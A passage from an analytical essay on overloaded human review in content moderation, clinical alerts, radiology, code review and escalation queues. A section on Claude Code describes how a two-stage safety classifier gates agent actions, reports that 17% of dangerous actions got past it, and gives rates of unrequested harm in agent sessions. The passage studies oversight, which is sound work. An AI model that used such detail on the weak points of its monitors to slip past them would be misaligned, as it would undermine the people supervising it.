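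The shortage also limited Facebook's knowledge of its own performance. The company normally estimates *prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. It could not do this for violent content or adult nudity in the second quarter because it prioritised removing harmful content. It was therefore short of reviewers for first decisions, appeals and measurement at the same time. U.S. Bank had similarly stopped its below-threshold tests when it lacked the staff to act on them.

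### Which comparisons are reliable

The Instagram figures are the best evidence that missing reviewers reduced enforcement. Enforcement against suicide and child exploitation content fell sharply after the moderators were sent home and returned to its earlier levels in the next quarter. Returning reviewers may not account for the whole recovery, because review capacity was still below normal and the software had improved, but no other explanation fits the timing as well.

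Facebook's own figures for suicide content are much harder to interpret. The company had acted on 5 million posts in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came before April 2020. Moderators worked normally until March, and their absence can't explain the fall from 5 million to 1.7 million. The company also revised its suicide and self-injury figures for Facebook later, as Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021.)

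The rise in hate speech removals is weak evidence about reviewers. Facebook had extended its automatic detection to more languages, including Arabic and Burmese, and Rosen said this caused most of the increase. On the press call, a journalist asked whether people had posted more hate speech while stuck at home. Facebook could not rule this out with data, because its first published figure for the prevalence of hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11% of views, was for the third quarter.

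YouTube's total removals also varied widely before the pandemic. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives 8,988,500 for the second quarter of 2019, and the quarterly total had fallen by a third by the end of that year. The size of the increase in the second quarter of 2020 therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Removals were 87% higher than in the previous quarter but only 27% higher than a year earlier.

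The rise in successful appeals is more informative because it does not depend directly on how many videos people upload. Together with YouTube's admission, it is good evidence that wrong removals became more common. It cannot show how much more common they became, since different people may have appealed in the two quarters. The 2019 figures are also less comparable because YouTube changed how it counted appeals in June 2020.

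### Removals and reversals since 2020

Removals stayed high after the human reviewers returned. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, an average of over 10 million a quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. YouTube now says that its software acts alone only when its confidence is high, and that most flagged content goes to a person first.

In a later quarter, which ended by December 2024, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos, received 482,000 appeals and reinstated 72,000 videos, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Appeals succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 50% in the spring of 2020. Removals may have become more accurate, but people also appealed a larger share of them (5.1%, up from 2.9%), and the additional appeals may have been weaker. Reinstatements equalled 0.8% of removals, compared with 0.7% at the start of 2020 and 1.4%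 that spring.

Reversals are much more common in the European Union's figures, which cover more platforms and kinds of decision. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. The blogger Kieran Maynard calculates that the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on in the second half of 2025. The two rates do not establish a rising trend, because the second includes partial reversals and leaves out platforms that reported no outcomes.

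By Maynard's total, platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in six months. European law does not let them settle complaints by software alone. At six minutes per complaint, the work would occupy about 4,400 full-time reviewers. The real number depends on how long platforms spend on each complaint, which cannot be inferred from the reversal rate.

Meta reports its wrongful removals as a share of all content rather than of the content it removed, which makes them look rare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the quarter, and 0.1% of even 200 billion would be 200 million, though the actual number may be far lower. The IRS figure of 1.4% of tax returns wrongly selected is likewise a share of all returns submitted, not of those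 stopped. Meta also says that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

### Disputes over disabled accounts

Someone whose account is wrongly disabled can lose their photographs, contacts or business. In the European Union, the owner can take the dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions do not bind the platform. From June 2025 to March 2026, the centre received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which over 5,000 fell within its scope. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms supplied enough material for review in fewer than 150 of those cases.

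It overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review, compared with 52% of decisions to remove content. The 35% is uncertain because the sample is small and the platforms determined which cases entered it. If they supplied evidence mainly when their case was strong, more than 35% of all suspensions may have been wrong.

When a platform does not send the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions of all kinds that year. A default decision formally favours the user, but the account stays closed unless the platform chooses to reopen it. Some platforms said they could not find the content, and others wrongly argued that suspensions for repeated violations fell outside the law. A shortage of reviewers may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence of one.

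MyJoyOnline, drawing on BBC reporting, writes that Meta supplied relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account cases. Over 500 people had complained to the BBC about bans on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta frequently lifted a ban when the BBC asked about it. These reversals suggest that a second look could find mistakes Meta's usual process had missed, though the journalists probably chose strong cases. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, is now examining for the first time how the company disables accounts.

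YouTube closed 12 million channels in 2025 and allows one appeal for each, according to Creator Handbook, but did not say how many closures it reversed. It has said that it upholds most appealed closures. PPC Land reported that creators complained in November 2025 of appeals rejected within minutes. Rejections that fast could mean that human review was nominal or absent, but a person could also reject an obvious spam channel that quickly. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* found that YouTube restored some channels only after their owners had attracted attention on social media.

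## Hospital alerts and coding-agent permission prompts

Some systems require review in the middle of the reviewer's own work. A doctor may have to dismiss a warning before prescribing a drug, and a programmer may have to approve a command before an AI coding agent can run it. People answer these requests to get on with their work, so no backlog builds up. If the requests come too often, people can answer faster by reading less. The review then becomes nominal, and a manager can't detect this from the length of the queue.

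### How clinicians respond to more alerts

Clinicians override most on-screen alerts, and researchers commonly blame *alert fatigue*. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two versions of this explanation. The first is that clinicians receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The second is that they gradually stop responding to alerts they see repeatedly.

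The researchers studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the warnings.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and other differences. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

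The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and, at an acceptance rate of 21%, acted on 0.67 of them. With one more reminder, the rate would fall to 14.7% and the number acted on to 0.62. If the extra reminder causes the fall, adding it slightly reduces the care that the reminders are meant to prompt. The study can't establish the cause because it compared clinicians with one another. Lack of time would explain most of the 30% fall in the acceptance rate. If a clinician can act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, going from 3.2 to 4.2 lowers the rate by 24%.

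The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that busier people always review worse, although annual totals don't measure how rushed a clinician was at a particular time. The study also found little sign that clinicians responded less over time. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccinations showed an early peak followed by a decline, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

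An override can be correct, for example when the doctor knows that a patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Ancker and colleagues didn't check which overrides were wrong. They cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts, with no clear relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. Pharmacists had probably overridden nearly all of the removed alerts, so part of the drop would have occurred even if they responded to the remaining alerts as before.

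Newer research mostly supports the view that too many alerts reduce attention, but the evidence is weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of nurses in British hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and the study collected data at only one point in time. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, also from 2026, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, and positive ones in 14. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

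Interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) suggest that the timing and relevance of alerts matter as well as their number. Staff who open a patient's chart for one purpose quickly dismiss an alert about something else. Some participants felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that surveys its staff about fatigue could therefore get reassuring answers from people who no longer read the alerts.

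### Why reviewers miss what they rarely see

Reviewers can also miss important cases when they have plenty of time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 paper that lists many replications. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the *rare-target effect* or *low-prevalence effect*.

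*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test cases in one session, where half showed cancer.

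The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the later session. Of the 15 cancers they missed at work, seven were found by all six readers in the later session and each of the other eight by at least one reader, so none was impossible to see. False alarms rose from 20% to 27% in the later session, a difference that could be due to chance.

Besides the difference in cancer frequency, the radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would have narrowed the gap in miss rates. The sample is small, so the true miss rate in normal work could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

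*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners also miss rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

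One explanation for missing rare targets is that people who seldom find anything become less willing to report a doubtful target and stop searching sooner. Inattention also contributes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the images contained a target, and concluded that the 60 participants missed rare targets mainly when their minds wandered (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

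More time does not seem to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce these misses. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

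The rare-target effect means that escalating more cases can lead reviewers to catch fewer harmful ones. Suppose a filter escalates 100 cases, 50 of them harmful. If reviewers miss 12% of the harmful cases, as the radiologists did in the later session, the reviewers catch 44. Suppose a more cautious filter escalates 6,000 cases, 60 of them harmful. If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful cases, they catch 42, even if the organisation has enough people to review every case. Miss rates for fraud or online posts may differ from those for mammograms, but the example shows why the number of harmful cases that reach reviewers is a poor measure of safety.

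### Permission prompts in Claude Code

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

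A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands, like most flagged payments, are harmless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, so some of the decline may reflect differences between people with short and long sessions.

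The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that prompts work badly, because agents that don't have to stop for approval can do more work. But 13.6% is still far from reliable review, and fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was only 17% early in a session, before people had seen many prompts.

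### What replaced the prompts

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action. Reading files and making edits inside the project folder need no check. Other actions, such as running most commands or contacting a website, go to a quick filter that blocks anything doubtful. A slower check then reconsiders only what the filter flagged.

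| Anthropic's test, March 2026 | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the quick filter's false alarms, reducing the number people would have to review from roughly 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. However, it also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

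In the later test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the controlled test because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and it acknowledged in its March post that auto mode is arguably worse for someone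 who reads every command.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If the agent is running without an interface for asking a person, the software ends the run, so this rule fails closed.

Even a good classifier will eventually trigger that rule by mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after an average of 5,000 harmless actions. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but when an agent keeps trying similar solutions, the classifier may block each one for the same reason. Ending the run may also leave a task half finished, which can cause other problems, as when Waymo's cars stopped in intersections.

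### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Software companies also review finished code. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a *pull request*, and a colleague normally examines it before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mainly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026.

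In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests, and their total number had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

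The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume to estimate the changes for every 100 pull requests at the original volume.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
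| Approval or other review without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

The total number of reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have done about as much detailed review as before and approved much of the additional work with little visible scrutiny.

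Delays also persisted for pull requests that received a commented review. At the peak, the slowest tenth of these took more than about 114 hours from the first commit (saved change) to the merge. In 2026, the figure was still 73 hours, compared with 63 before the increase. The company's overall times recovered because more work bypassed detailed human review, with some receiving only nominal review and some being approved automatically.

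Other studies suggest that light review is common, though they don't show that overload caused it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Over time, people wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code on both AI-written and other changes. This may reflect less attention, but comments per line can also fall because changes get longer. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which would reduce comments per line by 43% if each pull request received as many comments as before.

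In open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The findings in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) are more favourable. Changes written by agents were merged faster than those written by people, yet changes from four of the five agents received more comments on average. The paper suggests that agents' changes may be merged faster because agents do smaller, better-defined tasks.

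### Was less review worse review?

The available measures of quality at He and colleagues' company show no sudden decline. The share of pull requests that people merged changed little, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also not disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

The merge rate is weak evidence, because careless reviewers approve bad changes as well as good ones. Reversals are more informative, but they mainly reveal faults that someone notices quickly and thinks are bad enough to undo. A security flaw or a design that makes later work harder could go unnoticed for much longer. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality but do not rule out hidden problems.

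Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. New code may have had more faults, or AI tools may have made old ones easier to fix. The company's data do not show which explanation is right.

The stable results could have three explanations. The old reviews may have caught few serious faults, so the company lost little by dropping some of the reviews. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Or the damage may take longer to appear. Finding out which is true would require giving reviewers changes with known faults, as Anthropic and Evans's team did in their own fields. The results of those tests are more worrying than the stable reversal rate, because the tests directly measure whether reviewers notice something harmful.

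### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that human approval loses its meaning when machines produce decisions faster than people can check them. They write *G* for the arrival rate of decisions needing approval and *H* for the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them, so *G*/*H* equals utilisation. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

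Romanchuk and Bondar assume that *G* can outgrow any fixed *H*, that the organisation values speed over depth, and that a named person must approve each decision because nobody is responsible for decisions as a group. While *G* is no greater than *H*, reviewers can understand what they approve. Once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor τ, they have too little time to understand each decision and rely on substitutes, such as a message that the automated tests have passed. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this as an abrupt change that affects the whole process. They offer no data, and say that their argument doesn't depend on the value of τ.

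The code review figures support the general idea but not the abrupt change. If reviewers had kept doing the same number of detailed reviews when their workload doubled, the share of pull requests with comments would have fallen by half, from 39% to 19.5%. It fell to 21%, which looks like a fixed amount of real review spread over more work. Comments are an imperfect sign of understanding, though, since a reviewer can read a good change carefully and have nothing to add.

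The abrupt change follows only if reviewers divide their time equally among cases. Seven reviewers who receive 120 cases an hour can spend three and a half minutes on each. If each case needs six minutes, they may not understand any of them. But they could instead review 70 cases properly and approve the other 50 unread. The share of cases properly reviewed then falls gradually as volume grows, and the organisation can try to choose the 70 cases that matter most.

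Keeping *G* below *H* is also not enough, because hiring more people gives reviewers time but doesn't make them expect to find anything. The radiologists missed cancers in images they could study for as long as they wanted, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that these people had the capacity to understand the decision, so their failure was not a responsibility vacuum. That fits the definition, but it means an organisation can avoid the vacuum and still have nominal review.

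Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that more automated checks make the problem worse, because reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. AI review has grown while human comments have declined, which fits this claim, although the rising volume could have caused both. But the claim is too general. A check that adds another reassuring message to every case may discourage reading, whereas the second stage of Anthropic's classifier removes false alarms before they reach a person. Such automation lowers *G* and leaves reviewers more time for the remaining cases.

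The conclusion about responsibility depends on the numbers and on Romanchuk and Bondar's moral assumption that a person cannot meaningfully be responsible for a decision they had no chance to understand. This assumption is convincing for a reviewer whose employer demands an approval every few seconds, and it is a good objection to controls that simply record a name beside each approval. It doesn't follow that nobody is responsible, because someone decided how many cases the reviewers would receive and how many reviewers to employ, just as officials at U.S. Bank decided how many suspicious accounts would go unexamined.

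Romanchuk and Bondar accept a version of this answer. They say an organisation can slow decisions to a rate people can verify, make someone responsible for the results of a whole batch or system, or accept liability itself and let the software decide. The second option requires the responsible person to know how often the system is wrong, which approval records alone can't show.

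## Escalation rules that take the queue into account

When reviewers can't examine every doubtful case, an organisation can still choose which cases they see. A fixed threshold works badly for this because it sends the same cases to an idle team as to an overwhelmed one. Operations researchers have designed rules that adjust the threshold to the backlog. These rules make better use of reviewers' limited time, but two models published in 2026 include no way to refuse a case, so when the queue is full, the only option is to let the software decide.

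### The price of one more case

In Wang and Rachev's model, the system knows two things when a case arrives. One is *q*, the number of cases waiting or under review. The other is θ, the current reliability of the model, which switches at random between a normal condition and one or more conditions of drift. The pair (*q*, θ) is the *state* of the system. Three costs then matter:

- Acting on the model's answer costs *c*(*s*, θ), the expected loss from a mistake, which rises with the risk score *s* and with drift.
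- Escalating costs a fixed fee *f* for the reviewer's work.
- The backlog costs *h*(*q*) per unit of time for as long as it lasts.

The aim is to minimise the expected total of these costs over an unlimited future, with later costs counting slightly less than present ones. Let *V*(*q*, θ) be the lowest total that any rule can achieve from a given state. One more case in the queue raises this total to *V*(*q* + 1, θ), and the difference is the *shadow price of capacity*. Nobody pays this price. It measures the future cost of the delay that the extra case causes. The best rule escalates a case if

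*c*(*s*, θ) ≥ *f* + *V*(*q* + 1, θ) − *V*(*q*, θ).

An escalated case can delay other cases by much more than it waits itself. For the team of seven reviewers who each complete ten cases an hour, the Erlang formulas show that raising arrivals from 60 to 61 an hour increases the average number of cases waiting from 3.7 to 4.4. Each additional case therefore adds about 0.7 hours, or 43 minutes, to the total waiting time, of which only about four minutes is its own wait. If arrivals rise from 67 to 68 an hour, each additional case adds 11.6 hours of waiting, although it waits only 27 minutes itself. A rule based only on the next case's own wait therefore sends far too many cases to a busy team.

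### Escalating less when busy and more during drift

A new case causes more delay when the queue is long, so the shadow price rises with the backlog. Wang and Rachev call the resulting rise in the escalation threshold *congestion shedding*. U.S. Bank also let its staffing determine what people reviewed, but congestion shedding assigns a penalty to the resulting mistakes and lowers the threshold again when the queue clears.

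The table applies the rule to figures from Wang and Rachev's simulation of a content moderation team, using two illustrative shadow prices. In the simulation, ten posts arrive each minute, a review costs 2, and acting on the model's answer costs 50*s*² in normal conditions and 100*s*² during drift.

| Shadow price | Threshold, normal | Escalated per minute, normal | Threshold, drift | Escalated per minute, drift |
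|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.6 | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 4.6 |

With a shadow price of zero, the rule escalates more posts than the team can review, even in normal conditions. Five reviewers who each complete 1.2 posts a minute have a capacity of 6 posts a minute, though the paper mistakenly gives 7.5. A shadow price of 6 brings the rate of escalation well below capacity.

The second result is that the system should escalate more when the model becomes unreliable. At a shadow price of 6, for example, drift lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.28. But drift can also raise the shadow price, because it greatly increases the expected number of escalations. If the price rose from 6 to 14, the threshold would stay at 0.40. If it rose further, the best rule would escalate fewer cases even though the model had become less reliable.

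Wang and Rachev therefore prove this result only under an added condition. The smallest increase in the cost of a mistake at any score must be at least as large as the largest increase in the shadow price at any backlog. They consider this typical of fields such as fraud and healthcare, where a missed error does far more harm than a delay. Yet their simulation probably fails the condition. A post with a score of 0 costs nothing to automate in either state, so the smallest increase is zero, and the condition holds only if drift never raises the shadow price. The threshold still falls during drift in the simulation. This is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Escalating more during drift is good advice for a team with spare capacity, but it may not be when reviewers are already fully occupied.

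The simulation also compares three policies. A fixed threshold cost 58.37, one that moved with the backlog cost 27.00, and one that also responded to drift cost 26.05. Responding to drift saved little money but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

The apparent saving over a fixed threshold is much less convincing. Under the paper's fixed threshold, an average of only 0.22 posts were waiting or under review, which implies that the system escalated fewer than 3% of posts and left the reviewers almost idle. With the paper's parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would escalate 4.2 posts a minute and cost about 23 a minute. If the published costs are also per minute, as the figure for the paper's threshold suggests, the 0.3 threshold would cost less than even the policy the paper calls optimal. The simulation illustrates the theory but does not give a reliable estimate of the savings.

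### The limit that no threshold can remove

The third result concerns the limit described earlier. If the safety standard requires more review work, on average, than the team can handle, no escalation rule can meet the standard and keep the queue finite. Let λ(θ) be the lowest rate of escalation that the standard allows in condition θ, and π(θ) the share of time the model spends in that condition. The average required workload is the sum of π(θ)λ(θ) over all conditions. If this sum is below the team's capacity, some rule can meet the standard and keep the queue finite.

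Suppose the seven reviewers can handle 70 cases an hour and must see 60 an hour in normal conditions and 120 during drift. If the model drifts 10% of the time, they must review an average of 66 cases an hour, which is within their capacity, but at 20% the average rises to 72, which exceeds it. The team reaches its limit when drift takes up one-sixth of the time, even though it has spare capacity in normal conditions.

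A finite queue can still be long. If drift lasts four hours and recurs every 40 hours, the required average is again 66. Each spell of drift leaves about 200 cases waiting, and a case that arrives at the end of the spell waits almost three hours if the team works in order of arrival. An organisation with a deadline for each decision needs more capacity than the theorem requires.

### Why accepting an answer teaches the system nothing

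Wang and Rachev assume that the operator knows how often the model is wrong at each score. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a system that has to learn these error rates. A language model answers questions and gives each answer a confidence level, based for example on how many of its 20 attempts agree. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue of experts.

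Let *h*ⱼ be the share of answers at confidence level *j* that are correct, and let *c*ₑ be the cost of a wrong one. The *marginal cost of deferral*, *M*(*b*), is the expert's fee plus the expected future cost of adding a question to a backlog of *b*. The best rule escalates if

*c*ₑ(1 − *h*ⱼ) > *M*(*b*).

This is essentially the earlier comparison, with *M* combining the fee and the shadow price. Saketos and colleagues also find that the best rule escalates less as the backlog grows.

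In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's opinion and 0.03 per round for each queued question. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. Consulting them carries a total penalty of at least 0.31 even when the queue is empty, so the best rule never escalates an answer that is at least 69% likely to be correct.

The system learns whether an answer was correct only if an expert reviews it, so it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. Suppose answers at one confidence level are correct 60% of the time, but the first three that experts review are all correct, which happens about one time in five. A system that relies only on these reviews will estimate the accuracy at 100% and accept every later answer at that level. It will then get no more reviews that could correct the estimate. Feedback also arrives late, because each escalated question has to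 wait in the queue.

Saketos and colleagues address this with an algorithm that uses the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the completed reviews. If a confidence level has no reviews, the algorithm treats all answers at that level as wrong. In a run of 100,000 questions, it takes 39 correct answers in a row to raise this cautious estimate to 69%. A new system therefore needs many expert reviews at first. The algorithm limits this burden by applying its penalty for delay to these exploratory reviews too.

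They tested the method on two sets of mathematics questions and one set of medical questions. A simpler rule that took the model's confidence at face value did about as well on the mathematics questions. On the medical questions, it fell short of the best possible rule by 20 to 65 times as much as the most successful learning algorithm did. Confidence levels were almost uninformative on the medical questions, and even when all 20 of the smaller model's attempts agreed, the answer was correct only 68% of the time. Even a rule that accounts for the queue perfectly can escalate the wrong cases if the confidence scores are poor.

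### The forerunner in content moderation

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) had already combined a review queue with the problem of learning from reviews. It cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

In their model, the system first keeps or removes each new post, depending on which choice has the lower expected loss. It then sends the post to human review if the expected loss from a wrong choice, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. The backlog serves as a rough measure of the shadow price. The rule needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing, so it can adapt when the number of reviewers changes during the day.

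The rule can also favour reviewing a case where the best automatic decision is clear over one that is evenly balanced. Suppose one kind of post is equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good. Whether the system keeps or removes such posts, it loses 0.5 on average. A second kind has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of harm and an 80% chance of doing 1 unit of good. The system should remove these posts if nobody can check them, but it then loses 0.8 on average, so reviewing them is more valuable than reviewing the first kind.

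Lykouris and Weng let the system send some posts to reviewers mainly so that it can keep learning. These posts go to the front of the queue, but only one can be in the queue at a time. This uses a small and predictable amount of review capacity, and an organisation that fears losing track of its software's mistakes could copy it without adopting the rest of the model.

### Adding refusal as a third choice

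In the models of Wang and Rachev and of Saketos and colleagues, the system can only automate a case or escalate it. Saketos and colleagues also limit the size of the queue, and when it is full the system fails open, meaning it must accept every answer, however unreliable. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, a shadow price above 48 would make the system act on the software's answer in normal conditions even if that answer was certain to be wrong. The software's answer may itself be a refusal, but neither rule lets the system refuse a case on the grounds that proceeding without a person is too risky.

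Lykouris and Weng's system can remove a post without review, which suggests how to add a third choice. Suppose a bank can approve a payment, refuse it or hold it for review. Approving a fraudulent payment costs $1,000 and refusing a legitimate one costs $30. A review costs $5 plus $2 for each hour the payment waits, and reviewers make no errors. If *p* is the probability of fraud and *w* the wait in hours, the expected costs are:

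- approve: 1,000*p*;
- refuse: 30(1 − *p*);
- review: 5 + 2*w*.

The bank chooses whichever is cheapest.

| Wait for review | Cost of review | Approve if *p* is below | Review if *p* is between | Refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | 0.5% | 0.5% and 83% | 83% |
| 6 hours | $17 | 1.7% | 1.7% and 43% | 43% |
| 12 hours | $29 | 2.9% | 2.9% and 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 13 hours | $31 | 2.9% | never | 2.9% |

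As the queue grows, the bank approves more of the safer payments and refuses more of the riskier ones. After about twelve hours, review is never worthwhile. The bank then refuses any payment with a fraud probability above 2.9% (failing closed) and approves the rest (failing open), because this costs less than applying a single default to every payment.

The balance depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. If a fraudulent payment costs $1 million, refusing it without review becomes the better choice once the probability of fraud reaches about 0.003%. But the limit on how long the bank should hold a payment rises only from about 12 hours to 12.5, because refusing a good payment costs at most $30 and waiting longer for review costs more than that. A long hold makes sense only when refusing a good payment is expensive.

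These figures include only the cost of each payment's own wait, which understates the cost of a review when the team is busy. At 68 cases an hour, the average wait for one of the seven reviewers is 27 minutes and costs about $0.90, which suggests reviewing every payment with a fraud probability between 0.6% and 80%. But each additional case adds 11.6 hours of waiting across the queue, which costs $23.20. With the reviewer's fee, a review costs $28.20 in total and is worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is between 2.8% and 6%. The bank would do better to approve or refuse the other payments without review, which would shorten the queue and widen this range again.

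### A fallback that sends every payment to review

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, includes all three choices but asks instead when a bank has enough evidence to let software approve or block payments. The proposed system randomly selects a share of all payments for an audit and waits until their true status is known. It then calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate for each range of scores. If that estimate is within the bank's limit, the software may decide the payments in that range. Otherwise, people decide all of them.

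In one example, people had found 85 errors in 6,643 audits, an error rate of 1.3%. The cautious estimate of that rate was 1.9%, just below the 2% limit, so the software could approve payments with low scores. That day it approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments. People had to decide the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones, which made 798 reviews.

This approach is sensible when evidence is scarce, but it does not account for whether reviewers are available. Deng tested it on three public transaction datasets and found that the workload varied widely, even without an allowance for changes in fraud. The next table shows reviews as a share of all transactions.

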